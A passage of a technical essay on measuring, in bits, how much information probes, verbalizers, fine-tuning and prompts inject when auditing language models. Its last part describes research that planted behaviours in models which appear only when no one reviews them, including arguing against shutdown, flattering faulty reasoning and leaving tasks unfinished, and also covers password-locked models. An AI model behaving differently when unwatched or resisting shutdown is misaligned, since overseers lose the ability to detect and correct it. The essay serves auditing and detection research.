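Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, formalise ease of extraction by limiting the observer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that the observer can use, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is the average surprisal under the best of them:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

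The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that $X$ brings:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which determine the enemy's plans but let someone who cannot break the cipher predict almost nothing. Decrypting them adds a great deal of usable information, even though it adds no information in the ordinary sense. A language model's layers can similarly add usable information by turning a sentence into activations from which a linear probe can read the answer.

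This answers the objection that activations cannot add anything, but the formula selects the best $f$ in $\mathcal{V}$ without counting the information needed to specify it. Even a simple family can contain a probe that encodes the answers. If the activations of the 1,000 names are vectors of 4,096 numbers and none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any list of 1,000 codes, some linear probe reproduces it perfectly. The usable information measured on those 1,000 people would be the full 13,288 bits, even for a model that had never seen any of the codes. The prequential code avoids this because it counts the bits Alice uses to send Bob every label he trains the probe on.

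### Charging an attack for its labels

Suppose an auditor probes an unlearned model with 1,000 four-option questions on the deleted subject. The auditor trains the probe on 200 of the questions, and the probe answers 55% of the other 800 correctly. Assume the probe always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.55 and splits the rest equally among the other three.

A blind guesser needs 2,000 bits to encode all 1,000 answers. A prequential code with two blocks uses 400 bits for the 200 training answers and 1,365 bits for the other 800, at 1.706 bits each, which makes 1,765 bits in total. The surplus is 2,000 − 1,765 = 235 bits. The training answers add nothing to the surplus because they count as both recovered and injected.

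If the auditor had tested the probe on all 1,000 questions after it had memorised the 200, its accuracy would have been 64%. The formula for multiple-choice answers would then have credited the attack with 487 bits, more than half of which the auditor had supplied.

The counting bound applies to the prequential code because the code's probabilities for all possible answer keys add up to one. But this surplus is measured against a blind guesser, and a probe can beat a blind guesser by reading from the activations which option is longest or sounds sensible.

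The auditor therefore has to run the same probe, with the same 200 training questions, on a model that lacks the knowledge. Suppose this control answers 40% of the 800 questions correctly, again with matching probabilities. That saves 62 bits. The other 173 of the 235 bits are not explained by the control, and they equal the difference between the two code lengths. The counting bound also applies to this difference, with the control's predictions as the reference distribution.

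The best control is a model trained the same way but without the deleted subject. A randomly initialised copy is too weak because it has learned neither English nor biology, so a probe might do better on the unlearned model only because that model can parse the questions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines the usable information in one variable beyond what a second provides, which fits this comparison if the second variable is the control model's activations.

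If the two code lengths are equal, this probe found no remnant of the knowledge, but a better one still might.

### Descriptions of activations in words

Some newer methods replace the classifier with a second language model that describes an activation in words. This injects much more information, because everything in the second model's weights counts as injected. The method in *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about activations, then tests it on information absent from the input text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) identify hallucination, vagueness and text inversion as problems with such models. In text inversion, the model works out the input text from the activation and answers from that text.

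Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether describers need the activations. They asked for facts such as a country's currency. A describer given the activations of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, and so did the ordinary model given only the input text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary model did better than the describer, at 68% against 61%.

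Li and colleagues then taught facts about invented people to only one of the two models. The describer scored zero on all six kinds of fact when only the target model had learned them, and averaged 27% when only the describer had. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so a faithful describer that knew the list could have guessed some correctly, and their argument that it would have scored zero is slightly too strict. But a describer trained in the same way averaged only 24% when the target had also learned the facts, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

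In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one model describes an activation in text, and a second checks the description by reconstructing the activation from it (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation, but it does not have to be true.

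*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication on Qwen2.5-7B, shows that descriptions can be useful for reconstructing activations even when their claims are implausible. One describer started its training on sensible guesses about the text and another on deliberately false statements. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 70% of the variance in the activations with the first describer and 68% with the second, even though 99.3% of the second describer's claims were implausible. A false description can thus carry information that only the model trained with the describer can decode, much as an optimised prompt can work while looking like gibberish.

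In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. But another model, given only the description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. The formula used for multiple-choice answers, with ten options instead of four, converts that accuracy to 3.0 to 3.2 of a possible 3.3 bits. This information comes through the activation, because the describer is never given the text, but it may be information about the input rather than any further knowledge in the target model.

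To separate description from recall, Lek and colleagues also compared each description with one from a closely related text that had a different answer. The right answer was more probable with the matching description than with the mismatched one, and this advantage grew during training. An auditor could use the same test but should not treat the advantage as a count of recovered bits, because a mismatched description can mislead the reader and so inflate the advantage.

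The source of the describer's knowledge matters less if the describer is a copy of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. They initialized the autoencoder from that model, and its descriptions sometimes named the study even for generic prompts. They acknowledge that the describer had implicit knowledge of the documents from the start. The study's name still came from the target's weights, since none of the documents were in the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder therefore extracted the name from the model, but this does not prove that the activation under examination contained it.

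*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more careful comparison, using three fine-tuned copies of one model, each trained to conceal a different word, and a describer trained only on the original model. At positions where all three copies process identical text, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time. Text inversion cannot explain a difference between copies that process the same text, and the describer had no training on the copies. The remaining check is how often the descriptions name the other two copies' words, since a describer might mention a common word regardless of the copy.

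## Counting the information in fine-tuning: parameters, examples and gradient steps

Unlike a probe, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Information about the target has to get from the training examples or rewards into the weights, and from the weights into the output. Each stage can carry only a limited number of bits and cannot pass on more than it received, so the stage with the lowest limit sets the limit for the whole run.

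Suppose an auditor fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on 100 four-option questions, using a LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the adapter can hold 640 million bits. But the 100 answers contain only 200 bits, so the run can inject at most 200 bits about the answer key.

| Fine-tuning run | Parameters (bits) | Labels or rewards (bits) | Most it can inject (bits) |
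| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, 100 four-option answers | 640,000,000 | 200 | 200 |
| LoRA, 8 graded attempts at each of those questions | 640,000,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 13 parameters, 90,000 graded attempts at maths problems | 208 | 90,000 | 208 |

In the second row, training uses only whether each attempt was right. The 800 grades could carry 800 bits, but they cannot reveal more about the answer key than the 200 bits it contains. The third row describes a real experiment, in which the parameters set the lowest limit.

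### Parameters

The nominal limit is the number of trained parameters times the number of bits used to store each one. This is a valid upper bound, because a file of that size can represent only as many different adapters as it has possible values. But it is usually far higher than the information in any target, and measurements of how much models store give much lower figures.

Morris and colleagues made the best-known measurement by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on their random 64-token sequences, which contain 704 bits each. One random sequence does not help to predict another, so if a sequence's surprisal falls below 704 bits, the difference is information the model has stored about that sequence. They added up these differences over the training set and enlarged the set until the total stopped rising. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000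 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not add storage.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to adapters on a small pretrained model. They distinguished attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, from MLP layers, which process each position separately:

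| What they trained | Parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole model | 2,200,000 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on both kinds of layer, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on both kinds of layer, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| 190 soft-prompt vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

An adapter can act on the output only through the frozen network, so how much it can store depends on that network. On a randomly initialised model, a rank-16 adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter. The frozen output layer was so weak that no token could get a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues also trained a single number that multiplied the model's output scores, the same kind of adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. A pretrained model poses a different problem, because it has been trained to predict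 ordinary text. Theirs gave the random sequences an average surprisal of 1,165 bits before training, so an adapter had to remove 461 bits per sequence before the method registered any storage.

Readings also rose with longer training. They were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, and the totals were still rising slowly at the end.

As with soft prompts, these measurements show how much was stored in a particular training run, not the channel's limit. On the larger model Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the attention layers stored 0.53 bits per parameter at one learning rate (the size of each training step) and nothing at three times that rate. The second run doesn't show that the adapter's capacity was zero. A measured figure can still show that an attack could have supplied the target. At 2 bits per parameter, the 40-million-parameter adapter holds about 80 million bits, or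 10 megabytes, which is more than enough for any answer key.

### Examples

The answers in a training set can inject at most their prequential code length, which is the total surprisal of the answers when the model predicts each one before training on it. Suppose an auditor fine-tunes a model on 100 written answers. The first ten have a surprisal of 120 bits each. The model learns the format from these, so the other 90 have a surprisal of only 80 bits each. The answers can therefore inject at most 1,200 + 7,200 = 8,400 bits, and a second pass over them doesn't raise this limit.

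The calculation covers only the answers, so it assumes that the auditor fixed the questions without using the target. If the auditor picks 100 questions out of 1,000 after seeing the target, the choice could carry 464 bits, more than twice as much as 100 four-option answers. The order of the 100 questions could also carry up to 525 bits. It seems unlikely that anyone would deliberately hide information in the order of a dataset, but an automated search for the most effective training examples might do something similar unintentionally. Drawing the questions at random from a list written beforehand avoids both problems.

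### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If each reward is only pass or fail, the rewards for $N$ sampled answers have at most $2^N$ possible sequences, so they carry at most $N$ bits. The text of the answers does not count as injected, because it came from the model and a random number generator, neither of which had access to the answer key.

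Each reward carries at most one bit on average, which it reaches when passes and failures are equally likely. If a model passes with probability $p$, each reward carries $h(p)$ bits on average, where $h$ is the function from the multiple-choice formula. That is 0.80 bits at a pass rate of 76% and 0.08 bits at 1%.

To test how much of a secret fine-tuning stores, Tan and colleagues planted random codes in a set of training questions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in two ways. One was supervised training, which showed the model the right answers. The other was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and favours those with above-average rewards. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit codes, while GRPO stored none of either.

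The eight-digit result follows from the odds of guessing the code. A blind guess has about a 1 in 90 million chance of being right, so nearly every reward is a predictable zero. The most frequent codes each came up in 384 sampled answers, and the rewards for 384 blind guesses carry about a ten-thousandth of a bit in total.

Training stored much less information about the two-digit codes than the ceiling allowed. The model made 1,536 attempts at each of the most frequent codes, and up to ten of those attempts were right. An ideal learner would have known the whole code after one success. GRPO made the codes only slightly more probable, and on average they were still less probable than they would be under a blind guess. A ceiling of 1,536 bits therefore can't be used to predict whether training will store a 6.6-bit code.

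GRPO does store information about answers that the model already produces often. On three-digit addition, supervised training and GRPO both reached about 94% accuracy. Tan and colleagues measured how much better each model compressed its 2,000 training answers than unseen ones, and subtracted the same difference for models trained on other sums. This left about 193 bits for supervised training and 57 for GRPO. The ratio is uncertain because each method had only three runs, but both figures are far smaller than the 48,000 rewards that GRPO received.

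Accuracy can rise sharply even after training on rewards that carry no information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers by coin toss. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training, and tested it on newly generated arithmetic word problems. One of these copies started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points across eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%.

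The coin tosses were independent of the right answers, so they injected zero bits about them. Reporting only the best of the eight runs would have added at most 3 bits. The result is not reliable, since only three of the twelve copies from that phase of training gained more than 10 points on average, and one lost 11.8. But the reward cannot have supplied the information behind the large average gains that did occur.

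Some of the information came through the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. Counting only rewards would miss the information that the instruction injects about the kind of task and the form of the answer. The instruction contains no arithmetic, so that must have come from the model.

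### Gradient steps

A gradient step adjusts the weights slightly to fit the current training examples better. Researchers often report how many steps it took to restore an ability, but this count measures training effort rather than information.

Suppose the training set is a single 50-token passage with a surprisal of 150 bits. The starting weights, the passage and the training settings together determine the final weights, whether the run lasts one step or 1,000. There are therefore no more possible results than possible passages, so 1,000 steps can inject at most 150 bits, the same limit as for one step. Randomness in training doesn't change this limit, provided nobody used the target to choose the randomness. The extra steps only help the model store more of those 150 bits.

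Tan and colleagues' eight-digit codes are an example of this. Each code contained 26.4 bits. Supervised training stored 4.5 of those bits when the code appeared once in the training set, 18.9 when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. Repeating a code increased the amount stored, but could never raise it above the 26.4 bits the code contained.

Choosing when to stop can add information. If an auditor saves the model after each of 1,000 steps, tests every version against the target and keeps the best, the choice adds at most 10 bits.

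Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, show how much the number of sampled answers needed for training depends on the optimiser. They trained adapters with one to four parameters on maths problems, using either GRPO or a search method that needs no gradients. The search method tries one setting of the parameters on 256 problems, counts the right answers and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting. Averaged over four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 sampled answers, while a typical GRPO run used 101,000.

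The difference in bits is larger still. The search method receives only a count between 0 and 256 from each trial, which carries 8 bits, so eight trials with 2,000 answers in total supply about 64 bits. GRPO's 101,000 rewards could carry up to 101,000 bits. The comparison slightly favours the search method, because it optimised greedy decoding directly and GRPO could not. The gains were also small, at 2.6 points for the search method and 1.1 for GRPO on grade-school problems. Even so, GRPO's large number of samples does not mean the improvement required that much information.

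Step counts are still a useful proxy in some cases. If every step uses new examples, the number of steps limits the number of examples, so ten steps with eight four-option questions each can inject at most 160 bits. Steps also limit how far the weights can move. Kulkarni and colleagues note that, with the usual optimiser, each parameter moves by at most about the learning rate per step. Doubling the number of steps therefore doubles the range each parameter can reach, which adds about one bit per parameter. That is 13 bits for a 13-parameter adapter, but 40 million bits for 40 million parameters, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

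Step counts can also be used to compare two models trained on the same examples in the same order with the same settings. Both receive the same information, so if one needs far fewer steps, the reason must lie in the models. They may differ in stored knowledge, or only in how easily their weights adapt.

### Learning to reason with 208 bits

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tried to find the smallest update that improves a model's mathematics. (The first author also led the study that found 3.6 bits per parameter.) Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ in place and adds $U\Sigma R V^{\top}$ to it, where

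$$R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two directions in which $W$ acts most strongly, and the $P_i$ are small random matrices. Training keeps all of these frozen and adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers share, so 13 numbers can change the whole network. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems, raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 76% to 91%. With four sampled answers per problem and three passes through the data, the training used 90,000 pass-or-fail rewards. These carry at most 90,000 bits, or closer to 72,000 at the starting pass rate of 76%. The trained parameters set a far lower limit of 208 bits.

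The adapter's 208 bits are too few to give the corrected answers to someone who knows only that 24% of the original model's answers are wrong. Even marking which answers are wrong would take more. Marks made by checking where the original and improved models' answers differ are at least 91% accurate. That accuracy takes at least $h(0.24)-h(0.09)=0.36$ bits per problem, or 473 bits for GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, which is more than twice what the adapter can hold. The 15-point improvement is about 198 problems, and if the right answer to each is one of 1,000 equally plausible numbers, correcting the answers takes about 2,500 bits in total.

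So the adapter did not store the corrections, and the improved model must have worked them out. But the paper also contains a second set of results for the same model, and these weaken the calculation. In those runs, which trained on harder problems, accuracy on GSM8K started at 88.2%:

| | Main GSM8K experiment | Runs on harder problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before and after | 76% → 91% | 88.2% → 91.8% |
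| Test problems gained | 198 | 47 |
| Bits to mark the wrong answers | 473 | 151 |
| Bits to mark and correct them | about 2,500 | about 600 |

With the higher baseline, 208 bits would be enough to mark the wrong answers, though probably not to correct them. The source limit is a better argument because it does not depend on the baseline. Training never used the test answers. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates and reported the best. Even if they chose it by test score, the choice added at most 2.8 bits.

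The same unmodified model scored 76% in one baseline and 88.2% in the other, so the prompt, the required answer format or the grading must account for 12 points. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the form the grader expected. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and that training may only have changed its style, for example by making its answers longer.

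Kulkarni and colleagues' tests on ten models support this cautious reading. With up to four parameters, three models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families gained at most 1.9 points. No instruction-tuned model, the kind Morris and colleagues used, gained more than noise could explain. Among the general-purpose base models, only Qwen2.5-7B had a large gain, rising by 10.3 points on a harder set of problems when four parameters were used. A few hundred bits can evidently make a large difference to some models, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how the model performed before fine-tuning.

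Supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. The adapter could hold at most 208 bits in both cases, so capacity alone does not explain the gap to 91%. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to supervised training having to fit every token of the written solutions, including wording irrelevant to correctness, whereas a reward depends only on the final answer. They also mention a second possible reason, that the written solutions did not come from the model. Training on the model's own correct solutions would help separate the two explanations.

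Rebuilding the improved model requires the frozen matrices, the random seeds and the code as well as the 26 bytes. Most of these additions contain no injected information. $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the model itself, and the random matrices are unrelated to GSM8K unless somebody tries many seeds and keeps the best. Morris and colleagues averaged over three seeds instead of choosing one. They did tune a few design choices on GSM8K with smaller models, such as the number of frozen directions, but choosing among a handful of designs adds only a few bits.

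### Compressing an adapter after training

A small update also leaves little room for memorising the training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee. Suppose the training problems are $m$ random draws from some population, and the update takes $C$ bits in a format chosen beforehand. With probability at least $1-\delta$, accuracy on new problems is then lower than accuracy on the training problems by at most about

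$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The formula omits a small term for the randomness of sampled answers. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, it gives 10 percentage points. For an adapter of 640 million bits, it gives far more than 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

The formula uses the size of the final update, regardless of how the researchers found it. Zhu and colleagues exploit this by training a large adapter with reinforcement learning, then training a tiny one to imitate it. They round each of the tiny adapter's parameters to one of five values, so each parameter takes 2.3 bits. In four fields, including programming and database queries, the accuracy they could guarantee was 9% to 51% higher than the original model's.

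An auditor can use the same method to lower the parameter ceiling. After training an adapter, the auditor compresses it by a procedure fixed in advance and checks whether the attack still works. If it does, only the compressed size counts as injected. For example, a compressed adapter with thirteen parameters, each with five possible values, takes about 30 bits. If it extracted a random 12-digit canary, which contains about 40 bits, the surplus would be about 10 bits. The larger adapter it was compressed from would not affect this count, even if that adapter had memorised the whole canary.

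### One unit for prompts, data and adapters

Prompts, training examples and adapters all have a size in bits, so they can share a scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure each of them as a program that has access to the model, and look for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. They build three kinds:

- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task.
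- A data program contains compressed training examples. It decompresses each batch with the model's help, trains the model on it and goes on to the next, so its length is essentially a prequential code.
- An adapter program contains the trained parameters, usually at 16 bits each.

Every program also includes its own Python script, which the counting bound excludes. The script takes between 2,080 and 8,376 bits and makes up most of the length of the shortest programs. A 13-parameter adapter takes only 208 bits, but its program would take more than 8,000 bits if its script were as long as the one for LoRA.

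They tested three models on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and instruction following. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. The scripts for prompt and data programs take about 2,800 to 3,700 bits, so the task-specific part was probably no more than 1,500 bits, which is less than half a page of plain text. A 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better.

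Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, data among the medium-length ones and adapters among the longest. An auditor who tests only one kind of attack may therefore greatly overestimate how much information the task requires.

The required program is also shorter after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that reaching the best scores took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes before post-training, but generally less than a kilobyte afterward.

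The largest of the earlier figures is probably much too high. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score, which is about the size of all its weights at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the training data at about 4 megabytes when compressed. A program that stored the data and repeated the training exactly should reach the same score with less than a thousandth of the length, so the lowest upper bound again comes from the examples rather than the parameters.

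All of these lengths are upper bounds, and they don't include the search for good settings. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many settings for each method and kept the best combinations of length and score, and this selection adds a few bits per result.

The drop after post-training may have occurred because post-training made existing abilities easier to reach, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues believe, or because it taught new ones. The second explanation is a real possibility for GSM8K, because the developers of both models had included its training problems in post-training. A short program shows that the model has the ability at the time of the test, but not at which stage of training the model acquired it.

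## How little training is enough, and what that shows

If a few examples are enough to make a model good at a task, the model may have been able to do it all along. The argument for this, which resembles the counting bound, is that the examples carry few bits and the ability takes many bits to specify, so the model must have held the rest. The conclusion matters for safety because people with few resources can bring out a dangerous ability if doing so takes only one example.

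In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested half of this reasoning by training models to show an ability only if the prompt contained a password. A small amount of further fine-tuning then revealed the hidden ability, so a little training can be enough when a model already has it. The other half of the reasoning is that a little training is not enough to teach a model an ability it lacks.

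### Excess description length

The prequential code length counts everything in the training answers that the model could not predict, including wording that no amount of training would make predictable. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract that part. Excess description length (EDL) is the prequential code length minus the code length of as many fresh examples under the final model:

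$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the surprisal of the $i$th answer under the model trained on the answers before it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average surprisal of a fresh answer under the final model.

Alice again sends Bob only the answers, and he trains on them as they arrive until he has a copy of her fine-tuned model. He can make further passes over the answers without receiving anything more. But he still needs $L_{\text{test}}$ bits for the answer to each new question of the same kind. EDL is the part of Alice's message that improved Bob's predictions.

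The 100 written answers in the earlier example have a prequential code length of 8,400 bits, with 120 bits for each of the first ten and 80 for each of the rest. If the final model still encodes a fresh answer in 80 bits, 100 fresh answers take 8,000 bits, and the EDL is the difference, 400 bits.

EDL depends on the training settings as well as the model. With a lower learning rate, the surprisal might take 50 examples instead of ten to fall to 80 bits. The EDL would then be 2,000 bits, although the model started with the same knowledge and ended with the same loss. Donoway and colleagues therefore say that comparisons between models should keep the settings fixed.

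Random variation can also obscure the result. If the surprisal of individual answers typically varies by 30 bits around the average, the total for 100 answers varies by about 300 bits, nearly as much as the EDL. Comparing two models on the same answers removes much of this noise, because both totals include the same easy and hard answers.

### Random answers, competing rules and answer formats

Suppose the correct answers to 100 four-option questions are chosen at random. Each answer has a surprisal of 2 bits before the model trains on it, and the answer to each new question still has a surprisal of 2 bits after training, because the model can't learn anything that helps predict it. The EDL is 200 − 200 = 0, however long the training lasts.

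For this result, Donoway and colleagues assume that the model starts with roughly equal probabilities. An overconfident model can improve by learning to spread its probabilities evenly, which gives a small positive EDL. A model that memorises the answers and becomes overconfident on fresh questions might need 3 bits per fresh question, which gives an EDL of −100.

EDL can be zero even when the model has memorised all 200 bits of the answer key. EDL is therefore the wrong measure for canaries and other secrets, for which the auditor needs the prequential code length. EDL suits abilities, which have to work on questions outside the training set.

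Another of their toy cases shows how a single example can make a large difference. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might respond "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may settle which kind of answer the user wants. If a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and each rule gives a different answer to the first question, the right answer has a surprisal of 10 bits. Training on that answer identifies the rule, and an ideal learner then predicts every later answer with certainty, so the EDL is 10 bits whether the training set has one example or 1,000.

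Donoway and colleagues add that even a yes-or-no answer can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule. This is true only if the answer is itself surprising. When all the rules are equally likely and each one determines the answer,

$$-\log_2 p(y\mid x)=\log_2\frac{\text{number of rules before}}{\text{number of rules left}},$$

so an answer removes exactly as many bits of uncertainty as its surprisal. If one rule says "yes" and the other 1,023 say "no", a "yes" removes all 10 bits, but it comes up only once in 1,024 times. On average, a yes-or-no answer removes at most 1 bit. The 10 bits are enough because they only select a rule, and the model must already be able to carry it out.

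Learning an answer format can produce similar figures. Suppose every training answer reads "The answer is" followed by a number that the model cannot work out. The number has a surprisal of 7 bits in every example, while the opening words have 12 bits in the first, 6 in the second, 3 in the third, 1 in the fourth and none after that. The surprisal of a whole answer falls from 19 bits to 7 within five examples, which looks like a burst of learning on a training curve even though the model is no better at finding the number. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself, here the number, which lowers the EDL from 22 bits to zero.

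A subject made up of many separate facts produces a different curve. Suppose there are 100 facts of 10 bits each, and every example contains one of them at random. The first examples hardly help with fresh questions, most of which are about other facts. The EDL per example rises as the model covers more of the subject, and falls again once most examples repeat what it knows:

| Training examples | Choosing among 1,024 known rules (bits per example) | Learning the format (bits per example) | Learning 100 facts (bits per example) |
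| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 180 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign of elicitation and an early rise as a sign of teaching. But the format column also falls, even if the format is new to the model. A falling curve means that the model learned quickly, which it can also do with some things that are new to it.

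### Experiments with few parameters and few bits

Donoway and a larger group had earlier measured how few parameters elicitation takes, in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold 1,600 bits, and 10,000 can hold 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes.

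An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the results across tasks, model sizes and model families. Performance therefore rises gradually with the number of parameters, and no obvious point separates elicitation from teaching. As with the 13-parameter adapter, some of the improvement may have come from learning the expected format.

*Bits That Count* (2026) directly compares elicitation with teaching on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits in a single example unlocked much of what the model could do.

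Donoway and colleagues preview their companion experiments on models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The EDL per token fell steadily with more data in elicitation, but rose at first in teaching. When they shuffled the labels, the EDL per token dropped to nearly zero, as the toy case predicts.

Their most convincing experiment changed what the model knew but kept the task the same. They first taught a model a component skill, such as multiplication, and then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. Teaching the skill first reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100. This shows that prior knowledge reduces the training a model needs, although other things could reduce it too.

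Donoway and colleagues also found that adapters started to lag behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, but at more than 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and more than a million in teaching. The lower figure cannot be a storage limit, since adapters absorb far more than that when the task requires teaching. They leave the explanation open.

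### Simple behaviours are cheap to teach

A small training budget proves little if what the model learned is simple. Listing the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers takes about 16 million bits, but the rule for multiplying fits into a few lines of code. So the list of answers can be far longer than the information training would have to supply.

A few hundred bits would probably not be enough to teach a network multiplication from nothing. But suppose somebody invents an operation, $a \otimes b = a \times b + 1$, and shows it to a model that can already multiply. The model needs only the definition, or perhaps two or three examples, to apply the operation to any pair of numbers. Teaching it takes very little information, even though nobody could have elicited it before it was invented.

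The problem is worse for behaviours than for abilities. Any capable chat model can mention birds in every sentence if a user asks it to, and the request contains perhaps 40 bits. Fine-tuning can supply those bits to any such model, so an auditor can't treat quick learning on its own as evidence that a model already tended to talk about birds.

The auditor needs two kinds of control. A control model lacks the behaviour and goes through the same training, which shows how much training it takes to teach the behaviour. A control behaviour is one that the model under test is not thought to have, and training the model on it shows how quickly that model learns new habits in general.

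### Training a fraction of an adapter

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, build a test around these controls. They look for behaviours that a model shows only in circumstances the auditor does not know about. The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps, but updates only a random fraction $p$ of the adapter's parameters. Another model then grades its responses to new prompts for the behaviour. The result is the ratio

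$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all the parameters}}.$$

An $R$ of 0.5 means that the restricted training had half the effect of the full training.

Kane and colleagues first planted behaviours themselves. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, to misbehave only when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) indicated that nobody would review the responses. Each copy learned a different behaviour: endorsing users' faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, arguing against its own shutdown, recommending tempting short-term fixes, or leaving tasks unfinished. For each copy, they also trained a control on the same prompts but with only good responses.

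They then tried ten attacks that did not involve training. Five supplied the beginning of the model's response, and five cast the model as a character other than an assistant. The misbehaving models revealed their secrets no more often than the controls did.

Limited training separated the misbehaving models from their controls. Kane and colleagues used 450 examples of each behaviour, without the system prompt that triggered it. With 5% of the parameters, every misbehaving model scored higher than its control. The gap was usually widest at 3% to 10%, but at 10% to 50% for unfinished tasks.

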